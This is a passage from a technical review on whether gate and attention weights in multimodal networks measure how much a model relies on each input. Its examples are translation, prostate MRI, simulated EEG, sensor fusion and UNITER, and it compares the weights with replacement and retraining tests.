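This is a micro-average, which weights every word equally. A second model, RMMT, retrieves the five pictures that best match the sentence instead of using the paired picture. It merges the five into one vector and applies the same kind of gate.

Gated Fusion scored 41.96 BLEU (out of 100) for English to German on the Test2016 test set. The text-only model scored 41.02, RMMT 41.45, and three earlier multimodal designs that the team rebuilt scored between 40.79 and 41.45. Gated Fusion beat the text-only model in only four of six combinations of language and test set, and its advantage was small compared with the effect of model size. Cutting the text-only model from 49.1 million parameters to 2.6 million raised its score from 38.33 to 41.02, because the larger version overfitted the small dataset.

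The gates of the trained Gated Fusion model were almost completely closed, with average values from $4.5 \times 10^{-21}$ to $7.2 \times 10^{-15}$ across the six combinations. RMMT's average gate value never exceeded $1.1 \times 10^{-11}$. Wu and colleagues found no individual gate above $10^{-10}$.

Gated Fusion's average gate weight started above 0.5, was about 0.48 after the first pass through the training data, and then fell gradually towards zero. Wu and colleagues suggest that the image features are useful at first because they come from a pretrained network, while the text encoder starts from random values, and that they add less as the text encoder improves.

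### What a mean near zero rules out

An average gate usually says little about individual gates, as the averages over features in SCOUT showed. This one says a great deal, because a sigmoid gate can't be negative. If $N$ non-negative numbers have mean $\bar\Lambda$, none of them can exceed their sum:

$$0 \le \Lambda_{t,r} \le N\bar\Lambda$$

The highest average for Gated Fusion comes from a test set of 1,000 sentences. *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation* (Caglayan, Madhyastha and colleagues, 2019) reports that Multi30k captions average about 12 words. That makes roughly 1,000 × 12 × 128, or 1.5 million gates, so even if one gate held the entire sum, it would be only about $10^{-8}$. Given that average, at most about 110 of the 1.5 million gates could exceed $10^{-10}$, and the direct count found none that did.

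The bound weakens quickly as the mean rises. With 128 features, the mean for one word can be 0.01 even when the gate is fully open on one feature. The argument also fails for gates that can be negative, since values of 0.9 and −0.9 average to zero.

A tiny gate could still matter if it multiplied an enormous vector. But Wu and colleagues report that the overall size of Gated Fusion's weights was 97.7% of the text-only model's, which rules out a projection matrix billions of times larger than usual. The picture therefore adds practically nothing to the vectors that the decoder reads, and replacing it with another should not change the translation.

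Vijayan, Bowen and colleagues ran that test on the published Gated Fusion model in *Adding Multimodal Capabilities to a Text-only Translation Model* (2024). The model's BLEU scores on two German test sets were 42.0 and 33.6 with the right pictures, and the same with random ones. They also tested it on CoMMuTE, a benchmark that pairs an ambiguous sentence with a picture and checks whether the model gives a higher probability to the translation that fits the picture. Gated Fusion was right half the time, which is chance. Allocation, contribution and reliance agree in this case.

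### Noise in place of pictures

The closed gates leave the higher BLEU scores unexplained. Wu and colleagues attribute them to regularisation, meaning anything that keeps a model from fitting accidental patterns in its training data. While the gates are still open, the picture vector disturbs the text vectors, which may make the model less prone to overfitting even if the picture's content is useless.

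They tested the idea by replacing the picture features with random numbers and training again, with three runs per model. Gated Fusion with noise scored 41.53 on Test2016, about halfway between the scores of the text-only model and the version with pictures. They did the same for two of the earlier designs, which gave 18 comparisons across languages and test sets. Models with noise beat the text-only model in 13 of them, and models with pictures did so in 14. The models with pictures scored higher than those with noise in 10 comparisons and lower in 8.

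Weight decay, an ordinary regulariser that shrinks a model's weights during training, made the text-only model score as well as Gated Fusion or slightly better. On VaTex, a set of video captions in English and Chinese, weight decay raised the text-only model's score from 35.82 to 36.32 BLEU. Gated Fusion scored 36.06 with the videos and 36.01 with noise in their place.

Wu and colleagues also tested RMMT on IWSLT'14, a dataset without pictures, by letting it retrieve some from Multi30k. It scored 29.03, against 28.62 for text alone, but weight decay alone gave 29.14, so the improvement need not have come from the images.

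These comparisons are strong evidence that most of the gain doesn't depend on what the pictures show. They are weaker evidence that regularisation is the cause, because most differences are under one point. Caglayan and colleagues had earlier trained a different kind of translation model on mismatched pictures. It scored the same as their text-only model, and both were 0.3 METEOR points below the model with the right pictures. If any extra vector regularised a model, the mismatched pictures should have helped a little, although a gap of 0.3 is within the variation between their runs.

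Regularisation also complicates ablation. Gated Fusion scores 0.94 BLEU higher on Test2016 than a separately trained text-only model, but this difference includes any effect the extra input had during training. Swapping the pictures in the trained model shows no benefit from them.

### Hiding words from the source

Models rarely need the pictures to translate Multi30k. Vijayan and colleagues cite an analysis of two of its test sets, which found that the picture could resolve an ambiguity in only about 2% of sentences. Wu and colleagues therefore hid words likely to refer to something visible, so that the text alone would be insufficient. They hid every word that occurs more than 30 times in Multi30k, except function words such as "the", which removed about 45% of the text.

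| Model | Visual input | BLEU | Gain over text only | Average gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | none | 11.39 | – | – |
| Gated Fusion | picture | 14.79 | 3.40 | 0.047 |
| Gated Fusion | noise | 11.40 | 0.01 | 0.032 |
| RMMT | retrieved pictures | 16.67 | 5.28 | 0.011 |
| RMMT | noise | 12.08 | 0.69 | 0.010 |

Pictures now helped a great deal, while noise hardly helped. Weight decay added only 0.27, so regularisation can't account for these gains. The gate weights also rose from almost zero to between 1% and 5%, which Wu and colleagues take as further evidence that the models needed the pictures.

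However, the average gate is a poor measure of how much each model gained. Gated Fusion's average was 0.032 when its visual input was worthless, about three times RMMT's average when retrieved pictures raised the score by almost half. Replacing RMMT's pictures with noise removed most of the gain but lowered its average gate only from 0.011 to 0.010. Wu and colleagues assumed that a larger average implies more use of the picture. That assumption is valid for distinguishing zero from larger averages, but not for ranking the four models in the table.

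Caglayan and colleagues had already shown by intervention that a model relies more on the image when the text leaves more out. They translated captions into French and paired each sentence with the wrong picture at test time. The wrong pictures lowered one model's score by 0.7 METEOR points when it was given complete sentences, and by 6.4 points when it was given only the first four words of each sentence.

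### Gates and the size of what they scale

As with SCOUT's shares, an average gate of 0.047 means little without the size of the vector it multiplies. A gate of 0.001 on a vector of length 1,000 adds as much as a gate of 1 on a vector of length 1. Small sigmoid gates are easy to rescale because a sigmoid is almost exponential when its input is far below zero, so subtracting 2.3 from the input divides the gate by about ten. If the picture vector were ten times longer, Gated Fusion could have an average gate near 0.005 and produce practically the same translations. The near-zero gates on full sentences can be interpreted without knowing the picture vector's size only because the vector would have to be absurdly large to compensate.

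The size of the text vector matters too, since adding a vector of length 1 changes a text vector of length 2 far more than one of length 200. A better measure of contribution is therefore the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \Lambda \odot v\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

When Wu and colleagues rebuilt UVR-NMT, an earlier design with a similar gate, they found that its picture vector was an order of magnitude smaller than its text vector. Even a fully open gate would add a vector only about a tenth as long as the text vector. They call interpreting the gate "meaningless" in this case, because the picture has negligible influence whatever the gate's value.

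Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2022) measured this ratio for their own translation model in *Beyond Triplet*. The model's gate uses a tanh function and can be negative, so an average near zero wouldn't show that the gate had closed. The ratio settled at around 0.15 during training, which they take as a sign that the visual input is effective. But that isn't much larger than the ratio Wu and colleagues dismissed. The gate also multiplies a vector that combines picture and text features, so some of the 0.15 may come from text.

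Zhu and colleagues' interventions are more persuasive. They built a test set of product titles that professional translators had found hard to translate without the picture. The model scored 45.93 BLEU on it, against 42.71 for a text-only model. Without the pictures, its score fell to about the text-only level. With wrong pictures, its score also fell but stayed above the text-only model's, and they suspect that regularisation explains the remaining gain.

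Vijayan and colleagues built a translator that uses the picture even though its gates are small. They added visual layers to a trained text translator, each with two gates that started at zero. They trained these layers first on captions with the words for visible things masked out, and then on Multi30k. The gates on attention to the picture reached only 0.035 and the others 0.2, far below the 0.8 and 0.95 of Flamingo, the vision-language model that inspired the design. They suggest that pictures may matter less for translation than for Flamingo's wider range of tasks. But the two models have different streams, so their gates aren't on a common scale. On CoMMuTE, the new translator was right 61% of the time with the correct picture and 51% with a random one.

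### Image use in later translation models

Later work supports Wu and colleagues' finding for similar systems, but it doesn't extend to current vision-language models when the text is ambiguous.

The closest replication is *Impact of Visual Context on Noisy Multimodal NMT* by Gain, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2023). They added a picture gate to a translator trained on 49.6 million sentence pairs, then translated English captions with simulated typing errors into Hindi, Bengali and Malayalam. The average gate was 0.000781 with the right pictures and 0.000780 with random ones. About one gate in 1,300 could still be fully open at that average, so the translation scores are stronger evidence of whether the model relies on the pictures. Average BLEU was 43.05 with the right pictures, 43.35 with random ones and 43.07 with the picture removed. Gain and colleagues also conclude that the pictures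 act mainly as regularisation.

Current vision-language models process picture and text tokens in one sequence, so there is usually no separate gate to average. Researchers instead compare translations made with and without the picture. *When Are Images Needed in Multimodal Machine Translation?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for Qwen3.5-9B, translating from English into Chinese. With the picture, BLEU rose from 31.19 to 35.73 on sentences whose ambiguity only the picture could resolve. On sentences with no ambiguity, it fell from 46.24 to 45.65, so a single average over both groups would have hidden most of the benefit.

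In *Beyond Words Alone*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 model configurations on translating Chinese social media posts into English. An automatic judge scored the translations from 0 to 3. Adding the right picture raised the average score by 0.280 on posts whose meaning depended on the picture, and by 0.050 on posts that required only knowledge of internet slang. Random pictures brought no comparable gain, which is evidence against explaining the improvement by regularisation or any other general effect of having a picture. The 0.280 gain doesn't apply to ordinary posts, because Li and colleagues chose the picture-dependent posts partly by checking that a picture improved another model's translation.

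Training on Multi30k can still weaken a model's use of pictures. Mąka, Andruszkiewicz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 8B on Multi30k in *Improving Visual Sensitivity of LLMs on Multimodal Machine Translation*. Its average BLEU rose from 34.8 to 39.0, but its accuracy at choosing the right German translation on CoMMuTE fell from 75.3% to 69.3%. The same procedure raised CoMMuTE accuracy from 75.0% to 83.1% for French and from 74.0% to 78.0% for Czech. Mąka and colleagues suspect that German is close enough to English for the model to learn the captions from text alone, but they have not tested this.

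## Gates tested by replacement and by retraining: prostate MRI and simulated EEG

The translation gates were easy to interpret because they were almost exactly zero. Most published gate averages are well away from zero, and it is hard to tell what a gate does from an average such as 0.5. Researchers can learn more by experiment. Replacing a trained model's gate with a constant tests whether varying the gate from case to case helps the model. Retraining the model without one of its inputs tests how much its accuracy depends on information that only that input supplies.

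### Three scans and one gate

In *Backbone-Conditional Behavior of Modality Gating in Multi-Modal Prostate MRI Segmentation*, Shu, Xie and colleagues replaced the gates of models that outline prostate tumours on MRI scans. They used 1,500 MRI examinations from the PI-CAI dataset, 404 of which show cancer serious enough to need treatment. Each examination has three scans. The T2-weighted scan (T2W) shows the anatomy of the prostate. The high b-value image (HBV) is sensitive to how freely water moves through the tissue, and tumours tend to restrict this movement. The apparent diffusion coefficient map (ADC) gives a numerical measure of the movement at each point, calculated from several diffusion images.

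A separate small encoder turns each scan into a feature map $F_m$. The model gives each map a score, and a softmax converts the three scores into weights. For patient $p$, the combined map is

$$F(p) = \sum_m \alpha_m(p)\,F_m(p), \qquad \sum_m \alpha_m(p) = 1$$

This gate assigns one scalar weight to each scan. Shu and colleagues report the weights from the first stage at which the network applies the gate, averaged over patients. A second gate then rescales the individual features of the combined map, but they did not analyse it.

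The combined map goes to a backbone, the main network that produces the outline. Shu and colleagues compared nnU-Net, a convolutional network widely used for medical images, with Mamba, a state-space model, which processes its input as a long sequence. They analysed 15 gated models for each backbone, one for each combination of five divisions of the data and three random seeds. All 30 models were trained with modality dropout, which blanks one scan at random in 30% of the training examples.

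### The same averages from a fixed gate and a variable one

For each model, Shu and colleagues measured how much the gate weights varied across patients. They then fixed the gate at its average over the training set and retested the model. They scored the results with a Ranking Score, the mean of two standard detection measures, and a Dice score, which measures how much the predicted outline overlaps the true one. Both scores run from zero to one. Specificity is the proportion of patients without significant cancer whom the model correctly clears.

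| | nnU-Net | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Mean weight on T2W | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Mean weight on HBV | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Mean weight on ADC | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Standard deviation of the weights across patients | 0.0033 | 0.0365 |
| Ranking Score lost by fixing the gate | 0.001 | 0.036 |
| Specificity lost by fixing the gate | −0.001 | 0.084 |
| Dice score lost by fixing the gate | 0.000 | 0.043 |

The two backbones have nearly equal mean gate weights, but the nnU-Net gate gives practically every patient the same mixture of scans, while the Mamba gate adjusts the mixture case by case and varies eleven times as much. The two groups do not overlap, since the most variable nnU-Net model had a standard deviation of 0.0047 and the least variable Mamba model had one of 0.0243. Reporting only the mean weights would make the two backbones appear to use the scans in much the same way.

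Even the Mamba gates vary fairly little between patients. With an average amount of variation, the T2W weight is between about 0.40 and 0.54 for most patients. Fixing the weight still lowered the Dice score in all 15 Mamba models. The effect on the Ranking Score was less consistent, with a standard deviation across models (0.038) as large as the mean drop.

Shu and colleagues conclude that the Mamba gate routes each patient's scans according to their quality. The replacement test supports the claim that the routing is specific to each patient. It doesn't show that the gate responds to quality, because Shu and colleagues did not compare the weights with any measure of scan quality. The weights might instead follow prostate size or the overall brightness of a scan, and later layers might use the resulting change in scale.

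Both backbones also give T2W the largest average weight, although Shu and colleagues note that the diffusion scans carry the main signal for significant cancer under PI-RADS, the scoring system radiologists use. This doesn't necessarily mean the models underuse the diffusion scans, because, as with the translation gates, a stream with a smaller weight can add more if its values are larger.

### What a fixed gate leaves in place

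Fixing the nnU-Net gate did no harm, but that doesn't make any of the scans unimportant. All three remain in the mixture, with weights of about 0.52, 0.26 and 0.22. The difference from removing a scan is plain in the formulas for how each intervention changes the combined map:

$$\Delta F_{\text{fix}} = \sum_m \big(\bar\alpha_m - \alpha_m(p)\big)\,F_m(p), \qquad \Delta F_{\text{remove }k} = -\,\alpha_k(p)\,F_k(p)$$

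Here $\bar\alpha_m$ is the average weight, and the second formula leaves the other weights unchanged. With an average weight of 0.22 and a typical deviation of 0.0033, fixing the gate at its average changes the ADC term by about 1.5%, while removing the scan eliminates the term entirely. For Mamba, the same calculation gives about 16%. The nnU-Net result was therefore almost certain in advance, given the nearly constant weights. It mainly shows that later layers don't amplify the tiny deviations.

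The test also does not show whether the particular weights matter. Shu and colleagues did not try a fixed mixture of one third each, which might have worked as well or much worse. An experimenter has to remove ADC to learn how much a trained model relies on it.

Shu and colleagues did test the models with scans missing, but to compare gated models with plain versions of the same backbone in seven scenarios. Gated nnU-Net models scored lower than plain ones in every scenario. Gated Mamba models scored 0.070 higher than plain ones without HBV and 0.034 higher without ADC. Each comparison is between two designs under the same conditions, so the results can't be used to rank the scans by importance. They also don't isolate the gate's effect, because the gated models had been trained with modality dropout, which makes a model better able to handle a missing scan.

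The full comparison of training methods separates the two ingredients. It gives these Ranking Scores on complete examinations:

| | nnU-Net | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Neither gate nor dropout | 0.736 | 0.649 |
| Modality dropout only | 0.729 | 0.671 |
| Gate only | 0.683 | 0.622 |
| Gate and modality dropout | 0.700 | 0.672 |

Fixing the gate of a trained Mamba model cost 0.036 on average. Yet Mamba models that trained with dropout and never had a gate did as well as those with both, at 0.671 against 0.672. A trained model can depend on a component that the same design could have done without, because the other parts have adapted to it during training. (The Mamba figures for dropout only and gate only come from five models each, the others from 15, so small differences between them mean little.)

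The same adaptation limits what the humour-detection experiments in *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* can show. Models trained with constant weights did about as well as models trained with learned gates, but this doesn't show what would happen if the learned gates were held constant after training.

To explain the difference between their backbones, Shu and colleagues propose that a gate is redundant in a convolutional network, which has separate filters for each input channel and can learn to weight the scans without one. A state-space model has no such mechanism, so the gate supplies it. This is plausible, but the two backbones also differ in many other ways. Shu and colleagues also trained a gated 3D U-Net, another convolutional network, and could have checked whether its gate weights were equally constant, but they analyzed the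 gates only in nnU-Net and Mamba.

### Seven features of one simulated signal

Retraining measures something different from replacement. *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG* (Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) compared gate weights directly with the results of retraining. EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The model's gated inputs are seven summary features of a single EEG signal, not separate modalities. The study is still relevant to modality shares because its gates have the same form as gates on modalities, and researchers interpret both in the same way. EEG researchers, for instance, report learned weights of this kind as the importance of each electrode.

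Deshmukh and colleagues simulated the signals with the Jansen–Rit model, a set of equations for interacting groups of neurons. A neural network then estimated four settings of the simulation from the signal, such as the strength of the connections between the groups. For each setting, the network outputs a probability distribution over possible values. The researchers knew the correct values because they chose the settings.

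The seven features describe the shape, strength and rhythm of the signal at five electrodes. After standardisation, each feature $i$ has a value $z_i$ with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A small network reads all seven features and produces a weight $\alpha_i$ for each, and the main network receives the product $\alpha_i z_i$. One version uses independent sigmoid weights, and another uses softmax weights. The importance score is

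$$I_i = \mathrm{mean}\big(|z_i|\,\alpha_i\big)$$

with the mean taken over simulations, electrodes and training runs. Unlike SCOUT's shares, this score multiplies each weight by the size of the feature before averaging.

For comparison, Deshmukh and colleagues removed one feature at a time and retrained the network from scratch. They repeated this with nine random seeds and measured the drop in $R^2$, the proportion of the variation in the true settings that the estimates explain. Each retrained network used the same simulated training data as the full network with the same seed.

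| Feature | Drop in R² without it | Sigmoid gate score | Softmax gate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total signal power | 0.210 | 0.343 | 0.094 |
| Kurtosis | 0.042 | 0.349 | 0.087 |
| Skewness | 0.041 | 0.451 | 0.123 |
| Hjorth complexity | 0.041 | 0.471 | 0.124 |
| Hjorth mobility | 0.031 | 0.595 | 0.126 |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 | 0.594 | 0.132 |
| Spectral slope | 0.002 | 0.443 | 0.124 |

When importance was measured by retraining, total signal power mattered five times as much as any other feature. It ranked last by sigmoid gate weight and second last by softmax gate weight. Over all seven features, the rank correlation between gate weight and importance measured by retraining averaged −0.61 for the sigmoid gate and −0.56 for the softmax gate, and it was negative for every seed.

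The gated networks performed the task reasonably well, with a mean $R^2$ of 0.792 for the sigmoid gate and 0.761 for the softmax gate, compared with 0.791 without a gate. The two gates also agreed moderately on the ranking (a correlation of 0.64), so their weights were not random. A researcher who checked only whether the weights were stable across gate designs would have been reassured.

The size of the negative correlation is less certain than its sign, because there are only seven features and several are nearly tied. Three have drops of 0.041 or 0.042, and five have softmax scores between 0.123 and 0.132. Without total signal power, the sigmoid and softmax correlations both weaken to −0.41. Without dominant frequency as well, they are −0.30 for sigmoid and −0.33 for softmax.

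They also weaken to −0.30 and −0.21 when the raw gate weights replace the scores, so part of the disagreement must come from multiplying by $|z_i|$. Standardisation gives every feature the same standard deviation, but not the same mean absolute value, which is about 0.8 for a feature with a bell-shaped distribution. A feature that is −0.1 in 99% of simulations and 9.9 in the other 1% has a mean absolute value of only about 0.2, so with the same gate weight it would get about a quarter of the bell-shaped feature's score. If total signal power has a few very large values, that alone would lower its score.

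### What retraining can and cannot establish

Deshmukh and colleagues call retraining the gold standard and describe it as causal by construction. It does show the effect of leaving a feature out of training. But as with the reduced versions of SCOUT, the new network can learn to get the same information from the remaining features.

Suppose a network has to estimate a quantity $y$ that averages zero, and has two features that are both exact copies of $y$. It computes

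$$\hat y = 0.9\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2$$

Retraining without $x_1$ leaves $R^2$ at 1, because the new network can rely entirely on $x_2$. Setting $x_1$ to zero in the original network reduces the estimate to $0.1y$ and $R^2$ to 0.19. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would describe the original network fairly well, but retraining would give both features an importance of zero.

Some of the EEG features overlap in this way. Dominant frequency, Hjorth mobility and spectral slope all describe how the signal's energy is spread over fast and slow rhythms. The trained network may lean heavily on dominant frequency, as the gate suggests, even though a new network can manage almost as well without it. The low drop of 0.012 does not refute that. Only an intervention on the trained network could, and Deshmukh and colleagues did not report one. (Such interventions have a weakness of their own, since they give the network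 inputs unlike those it trained on.)

The ablated models may not have had gates. The study reports 90 training runs, with nine seeds for each of ten set-ups. Three set-ups are versions of the full network, and the other seven have a feature missing, so the ablations cover only one of the three versions, probably the one without a gate. If so, the scores and the drops in $R^2$ describe different networks.

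Even allowing for these objections, the gate weight for total signal power is still misleading. Networks trained without this feature reached an $R^2$ of only about 0.58, while the network with sigmoid gates reached 0.79. Unless the gate makes up for the missing information, a network that accurate must be using total signal power. A large drop in accuracy after retraining without a feature is therefore good evidence that an accurate model relies on it, but a small drop doesn't show whether the model does.

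The network may be able to rely on total signal power despite giving it a low weight because the weight isn't very low. Its sigmoid score is more than half the highest score, and the main network can easily make up the difference with larger weights of its own. Information about total signal power can also reach the main network through the gates on other features, because the small network that sets the gates receives all seven features at full strength. If it opens the gate on dominant frequency whenever total signal power is high, the gated frequency value carries information about power too. Deshmukh and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a mask trained jointly with a predictor can encode the prediction itself.

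They acknowledge that they do not know what the gate tracked instead of importance, and that they used only simulated signals, for which the right answers are known. With real recordings, an ablation would need a substitute measure of accuracy, and the disagreement might not persist. They also mention experiments on artificial data that favour learned weights, in which the masks of TabNet, a model for tabular data, picked out the features that mattered. They recommend checking learned weights against an intervention before reporting them as importance.

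Gate weights are appealing because reading them takes much less compute than retraining the model. In this study, retraining for seven features with nine seeds each took 63 extra runs, at about three minutes per run on a laptop's graphics chip. A team that had spent weeks training a large multimodal model would struggle to repeat that training for each modality.

### Gates that respond to missing and damaged inputs

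Gates look more trustworthy in experiments that change an input and measure how the weights respond. The clearest favourable result comes from *Segregate, Refine, Integrate* (Filippakopoulos, Kallioras and colleagues, 2026), which presents a model that predicts sentiment in video clips from words, sound and vision. The model adds separate groups of learned tokens for audio and vision to a frozen language model. Each group attends to the output of its own encoder, and a gate scales every feature of the result.

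Filippakopoulos and colleagues ran the trained model without visual input on the test clips of CH-SIMS, a Chinese dataset. The gates on visual attention closed somewhat and the gates on audio attention opened, most strongly in the earlier fusion layers. The researchers had not trained the gates to do this, and they take the change as evidence that the gates control each modality separately and shift the model's reliance to the remaining input.

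The closing of the visual gates fits that interpretation, but the opening of the audio gates is harder to explain. According to the paper's description, an audio gate depends only on the audio tokens, which can receive information from the text, the audio encoder and one another, but not from the visual tokens. Removing the video should therefore leave the audio gates unchanged, and the paper doesn't explain how they changed.

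Gates may also respond to a missing input without mattering much for accuracy. When Filippakopoulos and colleagues trained the model without the gates on attention to the encoders, which had responded most to the missing video, accuracy at telling positive from negative clips fell from 84.3% to 84.0%. It fell further, to 83.6%, when they trained the model without the gates on attention among the tokens, which had barely moved when the video was missing.

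Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, damaged the inputs gradually and obtained mixed results. Their model looks for an enlarged heart using a chest X-ray, an electrocardiogram (ECG) and laboratory values. Each input yields an estimate $\mu_m$ of a hidden vector and a precision $\tau_m$, which is high when the estimate is confident. A learned reliability weight $r_m$ between zero and one scales the precision, and for each feature the fused estimate is

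$$\mu = \frac{\sum_m r_m \tau_m \mu_m}{1 + \sum_m r_m \tau_m}$$

The model had not trained on damaged inputs. Palo and colleagues blurred the X-rays, added noise to both the X-rays and the ECGs, and mixed the laboratory values with random numbers until none of the original values remained. The last column of the table gives the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a patient with the condition above one without it. The AUROC was 0.758 with clean inputs.

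| Damaged input | Weight when clean | Mild damage | Moderate damage | Severe damage | AUROC with severe damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory values | 0.366 | 0.304 | 0.196 | 0.107 | 0.769 |
| ECG | 0.447 | 0.396 | 0.357 | 0.513 | 0.745 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.554 | 0.560 | 0.565 | 0.570 | 0.757 |

The weight on the laboratory values behaved as a reliability score should. The weight on the ECG fell at first, but under severe damage, which hurt accuracy most, it rose above its value for a clean ECG. The precision rose as well, so the average product $r_m\tau_m$ increased from 0.123 to 0.230, and the model weighted a badly corrupted ECG almost twice as heavily as a clean one.

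The accuracy figures make the success with laboratory values less impressive. Replacing those values with random numbers slightly improved the predictions, and leaving them out gave an AUROC of 0.766. The falling weight may have protected the model from the random numbers, or the laboratory values may have contributed little to begin with. Palo and colleagues conclude that the weights are not a calibrated measure of input quality. They point out that training can't determine $r_m$ separately from $\tau_m$, because the fused estimate depends only on their product.

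Shim, Zhao and colleagues (2019) called such erratic behaviour fusion weight inconsistency in *Robust Deep Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion using Fusion Weight Regularization and Target Learning*. They studied NetGated, an earlier gated network, on a task with nine motion signals from a smartphone. In each damaged example, they replaced eight of the nine signals with noise. NetGated often gave one of the signals a weight near 0.4 when it was pure noise, and often gave it a low weight when it was the only clean one.

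To fix this, they trained the weights to reflect each signal's quality. During training, a separate classifier attempted the task from each signal alone, and the loss function pushed a signal's weight down when its classifier did badly. The same signal's weight then stayed between 0.06 and 0.10 when the signal was noise, and mostly between 0.33 and 0.45 when it was clean. Accuracy in this condition was 67.1%, compared with 62.9% for NetGated and 62.1% for a network without gates. The new weights are more informative because they are trained to track how well each signal does on its own, but they still don't measure how much the output would change if the signal were removed.

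Other designs set the weight of a missing input by a fixed rule instead of learning it. *CLoE* (2026), a method for outlining structures in medical images, gives a missing scan a weight of zero and divides the total weight among the scans that are present. An average over a dataset with missing scans therefore reflects both the rule and the learned weights. If a scan is missing for 40% of patients and has a weight of 0.5 whenever it is present, its average weight is 0.3. At a hospital that always acquires the scan, the same model would give it an average weight of 0.5.

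## Averaging over heads: the modality importance score for UNITER

In a multimodal transformer without a fusion gate, attention weights are the only weights an analyst can sort by modality. Cao, Gan and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to turn them into one number per modality in *Behind the Scene*.

Cao and colleagues examined two pretrained vision-and-language models, UNITER and LXMERT. UNITER passes words and image regions through a single transformer, where any token can attend to any other. LXMERT first processes text and image in separate transformers, then lets each attend to the other in fixed steps. They could calculate their modality importance score only for UNITER, because LXMERT's summary token can't attend to both modalities at once.

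### The score

UNITER-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in all. Its input starts with a summary token, known as CLS, followed by the words of a caption, a separator and the image regions, typically 36 of them, which an object detector has picked out. Models built on UNITER usually take their answer from the summary token's vector after the last layer. Cao and colleagues therefore treated this token's attention as evidence of which modality dominates. For head $h$ in layer $l$, the modality importance of text or image is

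$$I_m^{(l,h)} = \sum_{j \in m} \alpha^{(l,h)}_{\mathrm{CLS},\,j}$$

The score for a layer is the mean over its 12 heads, and the overall score is the sum over all 144 heads, which differs from the mean only by a factor of 144. Cao and colleagues then averaged the scores over Flickr30k Entities, a set of captioned photographs in which annotators linked phrases to image regions.

The score leaves out attention to the summary token itself and to separators, so the text and image scores don't sum to one. Rescaling each head's text and image weights to sum to 100% would give too much influence to heads that attend mostly to separators. Suppose one head puts 0.90 of its weight on a separator, 0.02 on text and 0.08 on the image, while another puts 0.70 on text and 0.30 on the image. Adding the raw weights gives 0.72 for text and 0.38 for the image, but rescaling each head before averaging gives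 45% for text and 55% for the image.

In UNITER, text scored higher than the image on average, especially in the middle layers. Cao and colleagues took this as a sign that the model "relies more on the textual modality for making decisions". But the score measures only how the summary token's attention is divided between the modalities, and they did not remove either modality to see how decisions would change. The score also misses image information that can reach the summary token through the word tokens.

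In another experiment, they sorted each layer's token vectors into two clusters and measured how well the clusters matched the true division into text and image, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The match fell from 0.36 in the first layer to 0.20 in the last. The two labels are therefore less clear-cut in higher layers, where it is harder to tell from a token's vector which modality it came from.

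### Specialised heads

Cao and colleagues also looked for heads through which image regions take in information from the text. They counted a head as image-to-text for a picture-caption pair if at least one region put more than half of its attention on the words. The most consistent head met this test for 92% of the pairs, and some heads never met it. About 22 of the 144 heads (15%) met it for more than half of the pairs. One region among several dozen is enough to meet the test, so this kind of attention was rare in most heads.

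A few heads also linked regions with the phrases that described them. In one head in the ninth layer, the average attention weight from regions showing animals was 0.285 to the matching phrase and 0.139 to a random phrase. For people, the figures were 0.165 and 0.106. But the attention weights did not reveal a general rule for matching. A classifier that used the weights of all 144 heads could tell whether a phrase and a region belonged together with 52% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used the token vectors from the fifth layer reached 59%.

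As with SCOUT's gates, an average over heads hides this kind of specialisation. If 22 heads put 0.80 of their attention on the image and the other 122 put 0.05 there, the mean is 0.16, the same as if every head put 0.16 there.

### Heads with opposite effects

Averaging also ignores whether a head's output raises or lowers the score of an answer. Suppose two heads each put 0.6 of their attention on the image. For each unit of that weight, the first head changes the score by +1 and the second by −1. Then

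$$\text{mean attention} = \frac{0.6 + 0.6}{2} = 0.6, \qquad \text{net contribution} = 0.6 \times (+1) + 0.6 \times (-1) = 0$$

If both heads raised the score, the mean attention would still be 0.6, but the net contribution would be 1.2.

This cancellation also makes interventions harder to interpret. Removing the image's contribution from both heads leaves the score unchanged, while removing it from the first head alone lowers the score by 0.6. A researcher would therefore find that both heads matter when testing them separately, but that neither does when testing them together. The two effects may also cancel for one picture but not for another.

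### Measuring the weighted vector

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed a partial correction, which replaces the weight $\alpha$ with the length, or norm, of the vector that the head adds, $\lVert \alpha f(x) \rVert$. It matters most for separators, whose large weights multiply short vectors, but it affects ordinary words too. In a typical BERT head, the length of $f(x)$ mostly ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times its average. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but rarity had almost no correlation with the attention weight (0.06). BERT's attention weights therefore barely reflect the smaller contribution of common words.

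Kobayashi and colleagues tested the measure on a German-to-English translation model by using it to match each English word to a German word. They chose the German word with either the largest weight or the largest norm and compared these matches with alignments made by people. In the best layer, using norms cut the error rate from 29.8% to 25.0%. A standard alignment program, fast_align, had an error rate of 28.4%. This is good evidence that norms recover word correspondences better than weights do, although a correct alignment doesn't prove that the model relied on that word.

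With several heads, the order of the steps matters. In the example of opposite effects, taking the norm of each head's output first gives 0.6 and 0.6, so the average is as misleading as the mean attention. Adding the vectors first gives zero. Kobayashi and colleagues add the heads' vectors first when they analyse a whole layer. They studied only text, but the same method extends to a modality $m$:

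$$N_m = \Big\lVert \sum_h \sum_{j \in m} \alpha^{h}_{j}\, f^{h}(x_j) \Big\rVert$$

Even this measure ignores direction. Suppose the image adds the vector (3, 0), the text adds (0, 1), and the answer depends only on the second number. The norms are 3 and 1, so the image would get a share of 75% even though it contributes nothing to the answer. A large norm could also be a poor guide in the translation model. When the researchers matched German words to the English word that the model was about to produce, the layer with the largest average norm had an error rate of 83.0%, compared with 41.4% for the best layer.

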